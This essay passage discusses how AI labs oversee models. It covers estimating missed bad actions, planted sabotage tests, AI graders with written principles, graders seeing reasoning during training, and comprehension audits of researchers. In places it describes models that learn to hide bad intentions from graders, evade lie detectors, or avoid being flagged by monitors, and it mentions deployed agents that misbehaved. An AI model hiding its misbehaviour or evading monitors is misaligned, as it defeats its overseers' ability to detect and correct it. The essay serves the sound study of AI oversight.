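If a monitor finds 40 bad actions and human auditors find 30, with 20 in common, there were about 60 in total. Together, the two checks found 50, so they both missed about ten. The method's weakness is that it assumes the checks are independent. Some actions may be hard for any checker to spot, and two models from the same company may well overlook the same things. The overlap is then larger than chance would produce, and the estimate of the total, $N$, is too low.

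Alternatively, a company can create the failures itself. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Chan and others in which an organisation directs an AI to sabotage the organisation's research and checks whether its actual oversight catches the sabotage. This gives a true catch rate, because the testers know what they planted. However, the rate covers only sabotage that people thought to ask for, and a model that hides something without being told to might do so differently. Chan and others also suggest tracing known defects back to see what human and automated review they had received. That would show which reviews fail most often, but only for defects that were eventually found.

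### Rewards in practice

AI judges already score widely used models during training. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* explains that OpenAI's graders are language models that read a record of what the model did and assign scores that help determine its reward.

Developers often give such judges written principles. Yuntao Bai and others at Anthropic introduced the best-known version in 2022 under the name Constitutional AI, and Anthropic has used it to train Claude. First, the model criticises its own answers using a principle, such as not helping with a crime, and rewrites them. It then learns to imitate the rewritten answers. Next, it produces pairs of answers, and an AI judge picks the one in each pair that better fits a principle. These choices train a reward model, just as human choices do in RLHF. In the original experiments,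 AI replaced people in judging harmlessness, but people still judged helpfulness.

Written principles greatly reduce the cost of oversight because they let a small number of people decide what millions of judgements should aim for. They help less when the judge lacks knowledge. A judge told to prefer the more honest answer will choose the one that seems more honest to it, and the principle will not correct a mistake that the judge shares with the model. Unlike debate, the method also has no opponent rewarded for exposing false answers.

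OpenAI aims to keep graders from seeing the model's reasoning during reinforcement learning. If graders penalised bad intentions in the reasoning, the model might stop writing them down but still act on them, much as models trained against lie detectors can learn to evade the detectors. However, a grader who can't see the reasoning sees only the work, which may look better than it is.

OpenAI has not always managed to follow this rule. It disclosed that graders had seen the reasoning in some training runs for models it later released, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear reduction in how well monitors could read these models' reasoning, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research, which studies the control of untrustworthy AI, mostly agreed with the analysis after discussing it with OpenAI staff.

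Even when developers follow the rule, a milder form of the same pressure remains. After its long-running model misbehaved, OpenAI built new tests from the failures it observed, improved the model's training and put it back into use. If a developer keeps changing the training until the monitor stops flagging the model, it selects for models that avoid being flagged, whether by behaving well or by hiding their misbehaviour better. This pressure is much weaker than in reinforcement learning, because the developer makes a handful of choices rather than millions.

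Monitoring during training also raises the question of when a run should go ahead. In August, OpenAI said that it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered this evidence from smaller runs, and restarted it on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. A safety case for training would present the evidence as an argument that others could examine before the run began. Making this argument before training, and not just before deployment, makes sense if a model can do damage before release, as OpenAI's agents did. But a safety case for training is harder to write than one for deployment, because developers have to predict the behaviour of a model that does not exist yet. Results from smaller runs help only if the larger model does not acquire new ways to mislead its graders and monitors.

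### Do laboratories use scalable oversight protocols?

Bodkin and colleagues write that no frontier laboratory has been documented using a scalable oversight protocol in production. Whether this is right depends on which methods count as scalable oversight protocols. If only debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling count, OpenAI's accounts of its own safeguards do not contradict the claim. DeepMind's 2026 debate runs were research experiments on contest mathematics, scored against an answer key.

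Taken broadly, the claim is too strong, because OpenAI uses a critique protocol as an inference-time check. Its code reviewer, which runs on every internal pull request, looks for faults in another model's work and reports specific problems to a person, who makes the final judgment. In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz presents the reviewer as "scalable oversight in practice".

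Still, none of these accounts shows a laboratory using a protocol designed to reward a model most for honesty when it knows more than its judge. AI graders with written principles come closest, but they are a cheaper source of judgement and do not in themselves help a weak judge assess a stronger model. Laboratories publish little about how they train their products, so they may also be using methods they have not documented.

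### Auditing what people understand

Bodkin and colleagues propose checking the developers as well as the code. In a comprehension audit, independent auditors who work inside a laboratory choose a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained. They study it, then call in the people responsible at short notice for a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, similar to a thesis defense. The researchers can use AI tools to find and display their work but not to produce answers.

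Every important aspect of the work must be understood by at least one of the people responsible. The auditors expect thorough knowledge of the design, the code and the reasons for the main decisions, and reasonable familiarity with the results. They do not expect anyone to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry can. They also look for evidence that the researchers understood the work when they approved it, rather than learning it for the meeting.

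The grade is a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the laboratory may not release anything that depends on the work, even internally, until the people responsible show that they understand it. Repeated failures would suspend the whole unit's right to release anything and require it to withdraw earlier releases. Individuals would not be disciplined, since people who fear for their jobs have more reason to hide what they don't know.

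The audits work by sampling. If a fraction $f$ of all pieces of work would fail, the chance that $n$ random audits find at least one failure is

$$1 - (1-f)^n$$

With $f = 0.25$, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one case. With $f = 0.05$, the same chance requires 90 audits. A modest programme could therefore detect a widespread loss of understanding, but it would probably miss a single piece of work that nobody had read.

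The case for the audits rests on the claim that approval without comprehension is meaningless, but this is too strong as a general principle. An interactive proof can convince a checker who could never have done the work, and a program can check a Lean proof that no reader follows. Nobody has such proofs for most AI research, though, so a reviewer there who does not understand a change has little to go on except another model's opinion. Even a researcher who can explain an experiment well could have missed a fault that the model hid in it.

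No laboratory has tried the audits yet, and Bodkin and colleagues describe their grading rules as immature. Auditors who depend on a laboratory for income or access would also find it hard to halt its releases. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, but neither commitment includes testing whether staff understand the work. If models begin to do research that no human expert can follow, that research would fail every honest audit, and the laboratory would have to stop the work or lower the standard.
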